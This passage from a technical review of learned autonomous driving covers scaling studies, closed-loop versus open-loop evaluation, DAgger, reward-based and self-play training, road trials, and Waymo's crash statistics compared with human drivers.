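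Three studies have measured how driving models improve with scale: one by Zheng's team, one by Naumann's team, and *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025). All three fitted power laws, in which error falls by the same proportion each time the data or computation doubles, sometimes with a minimum it never goes below.

| Study | Training data | Open-loop error | Closed-loop result |
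| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10,000 to 4 million examples (about 30,000 hours) | proportional to (examples)^−0.188 | safety and comfort gains slow down between 0.2 and 0.7 million examples |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | 0.543 + 1.358 × (hours)^−0.396, where 1 is the error at 16 hours | no gain beyond 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | dataset of 447,000 hours | power law in computation | failures follow a similar curve |

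With the exponent of −0.188, doubling the examples cuts the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times as many examples. Naumann's formula is less encouraging because it includes a minimum error that more data cannot remove. At 8,192 hours the formula gives an error of about 0.58, so even unlimited recordings could lower it by only another 7% or so. Naumann and colleagues calculate that a 5% reduction would take about 273,000 more hours.

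That floor, however, comes from the small network, not from the recordings. A network with roughly twice as many image-processing parameters reached the same error with about 3,000 hours. Such extrapolations also tend to be too optimistic. A curve fitted to the results up to 2,048 hours predicted that reaching a certain error would take 4,793 hours, but it took 8,192.

More data can help even with situations missing from the training set. Zheng and colleagues left two of their 23 types of driving situation out of training: passing an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. With 50,000 training examples, the model made larger errors on these than on similar types it had seen. With two million, the gap was much smaller, and the model did better on highway obstacles than on some types in its training set. It had apparently learned to combine types it had seen, including fast driving and edging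 round obstacles at low speed.

### Whether the driving improves as fast

In two of the three studies, closed-loop driving did not improve as much as open-loop accuracy. Naumann and colleagues tested their models on simulated highways with almost no traffic and measured how far the car went before leaving the road. This distance levelled off at about one kilometre once the training set reached 256 hours, although the open-loop error kept falling as the data grew another 32-fold. Enlarging the planning part of the model did not help, nor did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to the car drifting into situations that the expert never recorded.

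Zheng's team used 100 reconstructed real scenes. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with more data, but compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly, and the early gains in safety and comfort tailed off. They suspect that, beyond some point, matching the recorded path more closely makes little difference to safety. The open-loop and closed-loop trends are also harder to compare because the scenes differed.

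The Waymo study found the opposite. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters to predict how several road users would move. With ten times as much computation, it was best to make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The researchers then briefly retrained the networks to drive a car along a route and ran each through 30-second simulations in which some of the other road users reacted to it. The number of failed drives fell along a curve much like the one for open-loop error.

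There are two reasons for caution in applying this to end-to-end driving. First, the networks received tracked objects, a road map and the state of traffic lights, not camera images. Second, a drive counted as failed if the car collided or travelled much farther or less far than the human driver had. This measure depends partly on how closely the car matches the human, so one would expect it to improve as open-loop error falls.

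Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier work found a mismatch because it compared models of different designs, whereas their own study changed only the scale. That does not explain the plateau at 256 hours, since Naumann's team also scaled up one simple design. Other differences seem more important. Waymo's networks did not have to process simulated images, they chose each action from 128 candidate paths, and their test covered a wide range of scenes instead of two stretches of highway.

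The mismatch is still large across different designs. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several published models on 433 scenes in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that renders reconstructed real streets. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from its route.

| Model | NAVSIM v1 score | AlpaSim scenes with a score of zero |
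| --- | --- | --- |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 217 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 299 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 247 |

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software, and it had the help of a rule-based speed controller in this test. Even so, DrivoR failed in half the scenes despite a NAVSIM score close to a human driver's. When Gao and colleagues adapted openpilot themselves, they found that longer training and imitating human recordings either brought no measurable gain or made the driving worse.

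### Better use of the same recordings

The benefit of more data also depends on how a model's planner works. Holtz and colleagues studied this in the CARLA simulator. Their network turns six camera images into a top-down grid of the surroundings, and the planner can use any cell. They hid the cells furthest to the left and right, then merged the remaining cells into blocks.

| Cells available to the planner | Bench2Drive success rate (%) | Open-loop error (m) |
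| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 36.4 | 1.45 |
| 6,000, sides hidden only during the test | 41.4 | 1.45 |
| 6,000, sides hidden in training too | 42.0 | 1.53 |
| 1,500 | 48.2 | 1.43 |
| 375 | 57.4 | 1.43 |
| 240 | 40.9 | 1.73 |

Reducing the grid from 10,000 cells to 375 raised the success rate by 21 points but barely changed the open-loop error. Holtz and colleagues think the planner with the full grid had memorised landmarks, because it gave high weight to scattered cells that were far away or hidden from view. Such weights are hard to interpret, but the second row of the table gives more direct evidence. The same trained network as in the first row drove better when it could no longer use the sides of the grid. Building a coarse grid from the start did not work, with a success rate of 40.4%, so the network needs the detail before it compresses it.

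They also compared two ways of producing a plan. A point estimator outputs a single path, which tends to fall between the options when several are reasonable. A diffusion planner starts from random noise and refines it into one of the plausible paths. With few recordings, the point estimator did slightly better. Beyond about 8,000 training scenes, it improved more slowly, while the diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset.

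Adding 8,000 new routes raised the diffusion planner's success rate from 55.3% to 72.7%, and the planner learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, adding many more hours of training data from one small town often made the driving worse. The program that generated the new routes spread them over many locations and varied the distances and the traffic, which is a likely reason for the difference. But it drew the routes from all of CARLA's towns, where Bench2Drive also tests, so some of the gain may come from the planner's familiarity with the streets.

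The extra data did not remove every shortcut. The final model, BevAD, succeeded less often on Fail2Drive's changed routes. On Bench2Drive, it ran a red light in 19% of its failed drives. In one situation, it stopped for pedestrians at a crossing, then drove through the red light once they had passed. Holtz and colleagues see this as a sign of causal confusion.

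## Training that goes beyond imitation

Even with more recordings, the network learns only from situations an expert got into, and only by matching what the expert did. Developers can expose it to other situations by letting it drive during training, and they can reward good outcomes instead of similarity to the expert.

These remedies also help identify the causes of failures. If a failure becomes rarer when another training method replaces pure imitation, imitation was probably part of the cause. But extra training of any kind can help, so the most informative studies compare the remedy with an equal amount of further imitation training.

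### The learner drives and the expert corrects it

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the method that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011, works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the network trains on the recordings.
2. The network drives, and a program records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert states what it would have done in each of them.
4. The program adds these answers to the dataset, and the network trains again on all of it.
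5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the version that does best in a final check.

In DAgger, the network still copies the expert, but in the situations its own errors produce. Training this way therefore tests whether imitation-trained networks fail because they drift into situations the expert never recorded.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space, so that a kart can fall off. The program learned a simple formula for steering from a small image of the game, with a human as the expert. Extra laps by the human did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never after fifteen. The learner and the amount of data were the same, so the difference came from who was driving when the program collected the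 examples.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle, much like the cars that stop and do not restart. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed Mario right next to an obstacle. With DAgger, the learner got stuck during training and learned to get out.

### Finding an expert for every situation

DAgger needs an expert that can judge any situation the car gets into, and letting a half-trained network drive on public roads would be dangerous. In CARLA, a rule-based program can be the expert, but its correction may come too late to prevent a crash. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which retrains SimLingo this way, therefore estimates whether a situation is still solvable before using the expert.

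Reconstructions of real streets come with a recording of a human driver, which RoaD, a method from 2025, uses as a guide. The model drives in simulation and proposes several plans at each step. The simulated car follows the plan closest to the human's path, and the resulting drives become new training examples. But the recording becomes a less useful guide to the right action the further the car strays from that path. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) adds that some situations a model gets into are harder to recover from than others, and that the corrections can be noisy.

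*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) trains the student on targets from a teacher program instead of recorded driving. The teacher first learns by trial and error in a fast simulator without images, where it receives the map and the true positions of other road users. The camera-based student then drives in the AlpaSim simulator. At each moment, the teacher drives on from the student's position for a few seconds, and its path becomes the student's target.

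They compared this with the alternatives on two camera-based models, LTFv6 and VaVAM. Each version was trained with two passes through the same 1,669 scenes, which changed only the planning part of the network. The scores below are percentages from 441 other scenes. A failed scene scores zero, as in Gao and colleagues' AlpaSim tests. RoaD's method of choosing among several plans cannot be used with models that output only one, so they tested only its recovery rule, which steers the car back to the human's path.

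| Further training | LTFv6, score | LTFv6, open-loop error (m) | VaVAM, score | VaVAM, open-loop error (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.5 | 4.34 | 3.9 | 6.78 |
| More copying | 12.8 | 0.60 | 25.2 | 4.43 |
| Recovery towards the human's path | 32.9 | 0.75 | 30.7 | 4.92 |
| Corrections from the teacher | 41.8 | 1.67 | 37.1 | 6.20 |

For LTFv6, more imitation training cut the open-loop error to a seventh but also halved the driving score. For VaVAM, imitation training alone accounted for about two thirds of the total gain, probably because the model had to adapt to the simulator's images and scenes. Training on the model's own drives added the remaining 12 points.

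LTFv6 caused a collision in 10.2% of scenes before the teacher's corrections and in 23.4% afterwards, so its gain did not come from avoiding other traffic. Da Col and colleagues point out that the car also drove further before failing, so the distance between collisions stayed about the same. VaVAM's collision rate fell from 18.6% to 13.5% with the teacher's corrections, but more imitation training alone lowered it about as much, to 12.8%. A change outside the network mattered as much as the choice of training method. When Da Col and colleagues limited how hard VaVAM's controller could brake and corner at once, the corrected model's score rose from 37.1 to 50.6.

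A second experiment gives clearer evidence against copying, because the student received the same map and true positions as the teacher, so poor vision could not cause any failures. A cloned network scored 68.2 on 10,000 recorded scenes and drove 0.25 kilometres per infraction. After the teacher's corrections, the same network scored 93.0 and drove 2.86 kilometres. After reinforcement learning without a teacher, it scored 93.9 and drove 3.47. The network was evidently large enough to drive much better than cloning had taught it to. The corrected version needed about 6,800 simulated drives to get close to the teacher's score, while reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million, though the teacher had needed 22 million.

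### Which failures become rarer

Gao and colleagues sorted the failures of their adapted openpilot by cause. They first trained it on recordings of human driving, then ran five rounds of DAgger in reconstructed scenes, using a program with access to the map as the expert. The table shows the number of scenes with a score of zero, out of 433 that they used to choose settings but not for training.

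| Cause of the zero | After human recordings only | After DAgger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving the road or the route | 56 | 16 |
| Front collision | 15 | 15 |
| Other | 20 | 4 |

Steering errors fell by more than two thirds, and most of the gain depended on the corrected examples. Front collisions did not change, but the expert had corrected only the steering, not the speed, so the experiment leaves open whether correction could teach braking. Avoiding the car ahead depended mainly on a rule-based speed limiter. Without it, front collisions rose from 15 to 76.

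Further recovery training may also bring less benefit once a model already drives well. *LaWanle* (2026) gave more of this training to a model that already scored 0.908 out of 1 in AlpaSim. The model coped better when testers pushed the car off its path, but on 57 undisturbed turns it showed no measurable improvement, and the car left the road more often.

### Adding a penalty for crashing

Correcting the learner still doesn't tell it that hitting a cyclist is worse than driving half a metre off centre. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, an early large-scale study from Waymo, added this information with a reward. Their planner received tracked objects and a map, not camera images, and training maximised the sum of two terms:

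$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the reward *R* collected on the network's own simulated drives, where γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. *R* is zero as long as the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and the road edge, and negative when it gets closer. The second term is ordinary copying, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the network in situations like those in the recordings, but only the reward guides it elsewhere.

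The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in them. The table shows the percentage of test segments in which the car collided or left the road, after training on the hardest tenth of the data. The last column gives the distance covered as a percentage of the human driver's.

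| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98 |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97 |
| Reward only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71 |
| Cloning and reward | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88 |

In closed-loop imitation, the network drives in simulation and learns to make whole drives resemble human ones, but it gets no reward for safety. On the hardest scenes, this step alone produced about half of the total improvement over cloning, so cloning's drift into unfamiliar situations and its lack of a penalty for unsafe driving both seem to matter. The combined method reduced failures by 38% compared with closed-loop imitation, the figure the paper emphasizes, and by 55% compared with plain cloning.

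On all scenes together, closed-loop imitation did at least as well as the combination of imitation and reward. The combined planner also covered only 88% of the human's distance, which gave it fewer chances to hit something. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large loss of safety. The planner trained on reward alone swerved, braked abruptly and failed most often in ordinary traffic, so imitation evidently contributes something that this simple reward does not.

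### Learning to drive without human examples

With a better reward and far more practice, a planner can do without demonstrations. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a privileged planner in CARLA with this reward at each step:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

*RC*ₜ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in the step. Each factor *p*ₜ is between 0 and 1, and drops below 1 for a lesser fault such as speeding. A collision ends the drive, so the car earns no further reward, and *T* is an additional penalty for collisions and red-light violations.

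After 300 million steps of practice, CaRL had a driving score of 64 on routes of one to two kilometres. PlanT, the predecessor of PlanT 2.0, learned by imitating a rule-based expert and scored 62. In this test, dropping imitation changed the kind of error more than the score. CaRL had fewer collisions but completed 82% of the route on average, partly because it missed motorway exits, while PlanT completed 96%.

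The contrast is clearer in a simulator built on nuPlan's recordings of real driving. Two planners trained by imitation, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, scored 84.6 and 89.6 when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, but 76.1 and 82.7 when the vehicles reacted. CaRL's score fell slightly, from 91.3 to 90.6. This suggests that the imitation-trained planners depended on traffic behaving as it had in the recordings. However, the planners differ in design, and a rule-based planner's score held as steady as CaRL's.

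In self-play, many copies of one network share the road and learn from the same kind of trial and error. The best-known example is Gigaflow, from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), the Gigaflow paper reported more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents. Gigaflow trained on CARLA's artificial maps but scored 99.16% on recorded American streets, about the same as the human drivers. Like CaRL, it receives the true positions of other road users.

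Sisask and colleagues tried to build a system similar to Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu, with networks a tenth of the size. The design that was better at avoiding collisions, a transformer, had driving scores between 17 and 29 on three CARLA benchmarks, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. It hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but lost points mostly for breaking traffic rules and making navigation errors.

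In one test, the researchers set up 63 encounters in which a car on a side road with a stop line and a car on the main road would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. When the researchers hid the stop lines and changed nothing else, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The network had learned to negotiate with copies of itself without using the stop lines, and it had received no reward for using them. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the same concern more generally: a driver that only maximises reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

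### Exploiting the reward and overfitting the simulator

A network trained on reward will do whatever earns it, including things the designers did not intend. Jaeger and colleagues found an example in Roach, an earlier CARLA planner. Part of Roach's reward was for driving at a target speed set by rules, which was zero at a red light. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some versions of the planner learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward at the next red one. Many stopped doing this with further training, but the final planner still slowed down as it approached green lights.

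Sisask and colleagues documented another case. Their simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The network learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed in CARLA. The other 84% occurred because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

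Designers can close some of these loopholes. CaRL's reward has a fixed total for each route, so a car earns nothing by waiting at a green light. Sisask and colleagues suggest a further penalty for driving through a junction on red. But they have not found a general way to tell whether a car gave way at a stop line, and they propose learning such conventions from human driving.

A small amount of human driving data may be enough to help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), planners trained in self-play on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of test drives. Adding 30 minutes of human driving lowered this to 16.8%. Training on more maps had a larger effect. Without human data, the collision rate fell from 42.8% with 10 maps to 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.8% with 50,000. This steep fall would be expected if planners overfit small sets of maps, and it suggests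 that training on a greater variety of maps largely solves the problem.

### Retraining large driving models

Developers now often apply such methods to models that have already learned by imitation. For example, NVIDIA trained a small version of Alpamayo-R1 with a safety reward, which nearly halved its close encounters. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the reported gains hold outside the training setup.

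In one training loop, DiffusionDrive proposes 20 paths for each scene, a second network picks the path with the highest predicted PDM score, and DiffusionDrive retrains on that path. Models trained this way, starting from the published model, gained 4.7 to 5.8 points on the scenes used to measure the loop's progress, but lost 7.5 to 10.7 points in Boston, which the loop never used for training. They also lost 3.8 to 6.4 points on other drives in the training cities, so most of the loss in Boston did not come from the change of city.

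Mistakes by the second network do not explain these losses. In a related run with a weaker starting model, the researchers picked each path by its true PDM score, and the retrained model still did worse in Boston. It had overfitted the old recordings it practiced on repeatedly, without exploiting any flaw in the score. By contrast, another weak model gained 2.9 to 4.3 points in Boston after copying human driving in 20,000 new scenes.

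The paper also includes a rare before-and-after test on a road. ReCogDrive's developers trained the model, which has about 2 billion parameters, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with the NAVSIM score as the reward. The second step raised its PDM score from 86.1 to 90.4. The researchers tested both versions in an electric van, in paired runs and in random order, without telling the safety driver which version was running.

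On a 144-metre route with a left bend, neither version finished any of its six drives. The safety driver took over after an average of 41.2 metres with the imitation version and 51.6 metres with the reinforced one, which got further in all six pairs of drives. If the versions were equally good, that would happen by chance once in 64 times. The reinforced version's advantage in simulation therefore seems to have carried over to the road, at least in direction. But neither version was trained on data from this van, and a model with a PDM score of 90 did not steer it round an ordinary bend.

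### New places and new obstacles

Evidence on driving in unfamiliar places is mixed. Jaeger and colleagues say they did not test CaRL in new towns because both of their benchmarks allow training in the test towns. The planner from Tartu avoided most collisions in CARLA's towns but sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns, which its developers attributed to the unfamiliar maps. Gao and colleagues' model improved from 0.182 to 0.460 on HUGSIM, a simulator it had not trained in, so its gains were not specific to AlpaSim. It did worst on turns in HUGSIM too.

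There is even less evidence about unfamiliar obstacles. The papers on OPTED, CaRL, the Tartu planner and the adapted openpilot report no test like Fail2Drive's, with walls across the road or construction sites without cones. Good results on other tests are not enough to show that a planner can handle such obstacles, because a learner driving in simulation reaches positions that the expert never recorded but still meets only the objects that the simulator contains. If every warning sign in the simulator came with cones, a planner that had learned to go round cones could practise for millions of kilometres without ever failing because it ignored the signs.

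## Road trials and fleet safety records

Real roads contain things that no simulator designer thought to include, so road trials are the best check on the failures described so far. But they are slow and risky, and the published ones are short. The longer records come from companies reporting on their own cars, most of which combine a learned driver with other safeguards.

### Thirty hours of recordings and two city routes

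*Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (Hawke, Shen et al., 2019) describes tests at Wayve in which a network trained by imitation controlled both the steering and the speed of a car on European city streets. The network learned from about 30 hours of human driving, recorded over six months. Its inputs were camera images and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The car was driving nearly straight or standing still in most of the recordings, so the researchers gave more weight to rare steering angles and speeds.

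They tested several versions on two routes, each about a kilometre long, in the city where they had made the recordings. The training data included parts of the routes, but neither route in full. A safety driver took over whenever the car drove badly. The cars covered 34.4 kilometres in total, including tests behind another vehicle, which are not in the table. The intervention counts are calculated from the published distances and rates.

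| Version | Distance (m) | Interventions | Metres per intervention | Open-loop error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One camera | 5,113 | 23 | 222 | 0.072 |
| Three cameras | 5,811 | 19 | 306 | 0.074 |
| Three cameras and image motion | 5,313 | 21 | 253 | 0.063 |
| One camera, first 75% of the recordings | 2,777 | 18 | 154 | 0.099 |
| One camera, first 50% of the recordings | 2,624 | 39 | 67 | 0.100 |
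| One camera, whole network trained, pretrained start | 260 | 10 | 26 | 0.097 |
| One camera, whole network trained from scratch | 823 | 27 | 30 | 0.141 |

The first three versions differ by only four interventions, so their order could be due to chance. The last two, the only ones in the table that the researchers trained end to end, did far worse. In the others, the part that processes images had learned from public image datasets and stayed fixed while the rest learned to drive. Training the whole network worked better after the driving part had already learned, and that version drove 177 metres per intervention.

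Hawke and colleagues think 30 hours of driving was too little to cover the variety of real streets. The end-to-end versions did about as well as the one-camera version in the shade but poorly in bright sunlight. The poor performance in sunlight is a clear case of distribution shift on a real road, since the recordings dated from winter and the tests took place in spring. The season also complicates the results for smaller training sets, because the researchers removed the most recent recordings first, so those versions learned from less data and older data.

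Open-loop error also predicted driving performance poorly in these trials. The version trained on 75% of the recordings and the end-to-end version with a pretrained start had almost the same error, but the first drove six times as far between interventions.

Hawke and colleagues also dealt with the copycat problem by adding random noise to the motion input in half of the training examples, much as ChauffeurNet's developers erased the car's past trail. The version with motion input stopped successfully behind another car in 81% of 36 attempts, compared with 65% of 40 for the version with three cameras alone. The difference is encouraging but could be due to chance.

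### openpilot learns from its own driving

comma.ai develops openpilot, the driver-assistance software that Gao and colleagues adapted. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a design with two networks. The first processes camera images and stays fixed after its own training. The second uses the last two seconds of its output to choose a steering curvature and an acceleration.

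The second network was trained in three ways. One version learned only from recordings, and the other two learned from their own driving in different simulators. The first simulator warps recorded images to show the road from a slightly different position. The second is a world model, a network that generates the next video frame from earlier frames and the car's movement. In both simulators, a teacher model is given the human driver's position a few seconds later and supplies a path back to that point.

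| | Recordings only | Warped images | World model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returned to a normal lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open-loop error | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The version trained on recordings had the lowest open-loop error but drove far worse than the other two. The driving tests used MetaDrive, a different simulator from the one the other two had trained in, so their success was not merely the result of overfitting to their training simulator.

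However, training in a simulator created a new shortcut. Warping an image leaves distortions that depend on how far the car has moved from its recorded position. The network learned to predict the correct steering from these distortions, a method that would be useless on a road. Goff and colleagues countered this by adding noise that limits the image network's output to roughly 700 bits of information.

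They then released both simulator-trained versions to a group of 500 openpilot users for about two months. Users made 47,047 trips with the first version and had it switched on for 48% of the distance. They made 40,026 trips with the second and had it on for 52%. These figures show that people found the system usable, but don't measure its safety, since drivers could choose to switch it on only where they trusted it. The road results also don't include the version trained on recordings alone, so it can be compared with the other two only in simulation.

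Goff and colleagues call this the first use of end-to-end training, without hand-made features, in a driver-assistance system on real roads. That description fits the steering, but a conventional cruise control set the speed, using radar and the detected position of the car ahead.

Lao Siji, a 2026 adaptation by Gao and colleagues, keeps this division between learned steering and rule-based speed. They left the image network fixed and retrained only 5% of the parameters. The model's average score in their reconstructed scenes rose from 0.377 to 0.766 after training on human recordings, and to 0.907 after it also learned from its own driving. The number of scenes in which the car left its route during a turn fell from 21 to 3.

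Braking and timing remain weak. In 31 of the 35 front collisions where the human driver's timing was known, the car was ahead of where the human had been, typically by two seconds. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements and cannot make room for a car that arrives early, which may explain some of these collisions. Lao Siji's results all come from benchmarks and simulators, so openpilot's use on roads is not evidence about the adapted version.

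### Wayve in new cities

Wayve's current system is much larger than its 2019 network. Fortune (2026) describes it as trained on millions of hours of data, without high-definition maps or hand-coded safety rules. This is consistent with Wayve's description of a single network in place of separate modules, but outsiders cannot check from either account what else runs in the car.

In June, Wayve (2025) reported on a tour of 90 cities with a single model. The total was more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan by February 2026, according to a company announcement published by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. The announcement calls this driving "zero-shot", which it defines as no city-specific fine-tuning before deployment. A city can therefore count as zero-shot even if the training data include recordings from it.

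According to Wayve's slides, the company had no earlier data from 14% of the cities on the tour, such as Varese in Italy, and limited data from partners for another 47%, including Seattle and Vancouver. If the percentages refer to the first 90 cities, only about 13 were entirely new to the model.

Driving in those cities is still evidence of transfer, because a model that depended on remembering every street could not do it. But it does not show how much worse the model drives in a new city. To show that, Wayve would have to publish the distance between interventions on similar roads, separately for cities with no, limited and plentiful data. Poh and colleagues made a similar comparison on NAVSIM and found that scores were several points higher on familiar streets.

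Wayve's results for new countries suggest that local recordings help a lot. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that after the company added 500 hours of US driving, collected over eight weeks, performance there approached its UK level. Training on British, American and German data together also worked better in each region than training on local data alone. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that adding US recordings to UK ones lowered the model's loss in Germany before it had any German data, though a lower loss does not guarantee better driving.

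EVMagz lists gains after further optimisation that range from 150% in the United Kingdom to 275% in Japan, with Germany and the United States in between. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting level, because a car that went from one kilometre between interventions to 3.75 would have gained 275%, as would one that went from 1,000 kilometres to 3,750.

### Staged hazards on Chinese roads

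In July 2025, ByteDance's car website Dongchedi and the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV tested 36 car models from more than 20 brands. All had Level 2 driver assistance, which a human must supervise constantly. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) reports that Dongchedi closed a highway for part of the test. The testers used mannequins and mock vehicles to stage 15 dangerous situations, including roadworks, sudden lane changes and pedestrians stepping out.

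ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that the cars passed 44 of 183 highway runs (24%) and 103 of 233 urban runs (44%). That leaves 139 highway failures, so the "216 crashes" in Electrek's headline cannot be right. The number 216 equals 36 cars multiplied by six highway situations.

iChongqing reports that 47% of the cars avoided the danger in a night-time construction scene with a truck, and 58% stopped for a child running into the road. Two Teslas, a Model 3 and a Model X, each passed five of the six highway situations. Fifteen models passed none.

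Each car attempted each situation only once, so small differences between cars mean little. A car with a one-in-three chance of passing each of the six highway situations would pass at most one in 35% of such tests and three or more in 32%, so it could easily finish near the bottom of the table or close to the top. Luck is much less likely to explain why both Teslas passed five when the average pass rate was 24%.

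Bloggers raised more serious objections. Some pointed out that speeds and following distances varied between models. Others suspected that people had intervened in some runs, or thought the situations were too extreme to represent ordinary driving. Dongchedi replied that it had designed the test to educate the public about driver assistance. Tesla came first, but ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) summarises its response as "rankings are not the goal".

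The objection about extreme situations matters less if the aim is to find weaknesses, since ordinary driving would rarely reveal them. Differences in speed and distance are a more serious problem because they make any ranking unreliable. The test also compares whole cars with different sensors, brakes and software, so a failed run does not show whether imitation caused the failure. The descriptions Tesla and XPENG gave of their systems in October 2025 and March 2026 do not establish what the tested cars were running in July 2025.

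### What Waymo's crash figures compare

Waymo has the most detailed record of driving without a human at the wheel. Its safety data page covers 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo vehicles were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had an estimated 1,023. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% fewer, but that figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes.

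Waymo has to adjust the human crash figures because they come from a different kind of record. US companies must report every driverless-car crash with an alleged injury. Human crash rates come from police reports, which miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also limits the comparison to passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

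The advantage varies widely by type of crash. The table shows the main types of injury crash, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 |
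| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end crashes, and other drivers probably cause most of them. *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 paper by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found from earlier data that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

The IIHS study is the best outside check on Waymo's claims, though it still depends on the company's crash reports and mileage. As IIHS describes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. This rate was 68% lower than for human drivers, and the injury crash rate was 81% lower. At the human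 rate, there would have been about 200 police-reportable crashes, so the result does not depend on a few borderline judgements.

San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes in Waymo's figures, at 90%, but the smallest clear reduction in police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, at 35%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. If San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes than police elsewhere, human drivers there would look safer than they are. The human benchmark also explains much of the variation in Waymo's own figures. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 across areas, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71.

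Streetsblog USA objects that average human driving is too low a bar, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare itself with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. It cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which it had 90% fewer injury claims even against a stricter benchmark of newer cars. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

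### Whose success the record measures

Waymo's safety record reflects the whole service, and the learned driver is only one part of it. The cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, a separate layer checks each planned path, and remote staff can advise the car in confusing situations. The driver learns from its own trips as well as by copying people. Waymo says its driverless miles now far exceed its recordings of manual driving. A program flags poor driving in the driverless miles, and the company generates better alternatives for the next round of training.

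The low crash rate is therefore good evidence that a system with a large learned component can drive safely, but it does not show that a purely end-to-end system would. Thirumalai told Axios that such systems could not meet Waymo's "safety bar at the scale that we operate". Axios notes that the standards Waymo promotes also favour Waymo, which has a head start. A direct comparison is not possible because, according to IIHS, no other driverless company publishes its mileage.

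### A low average with a systematic failure inside it

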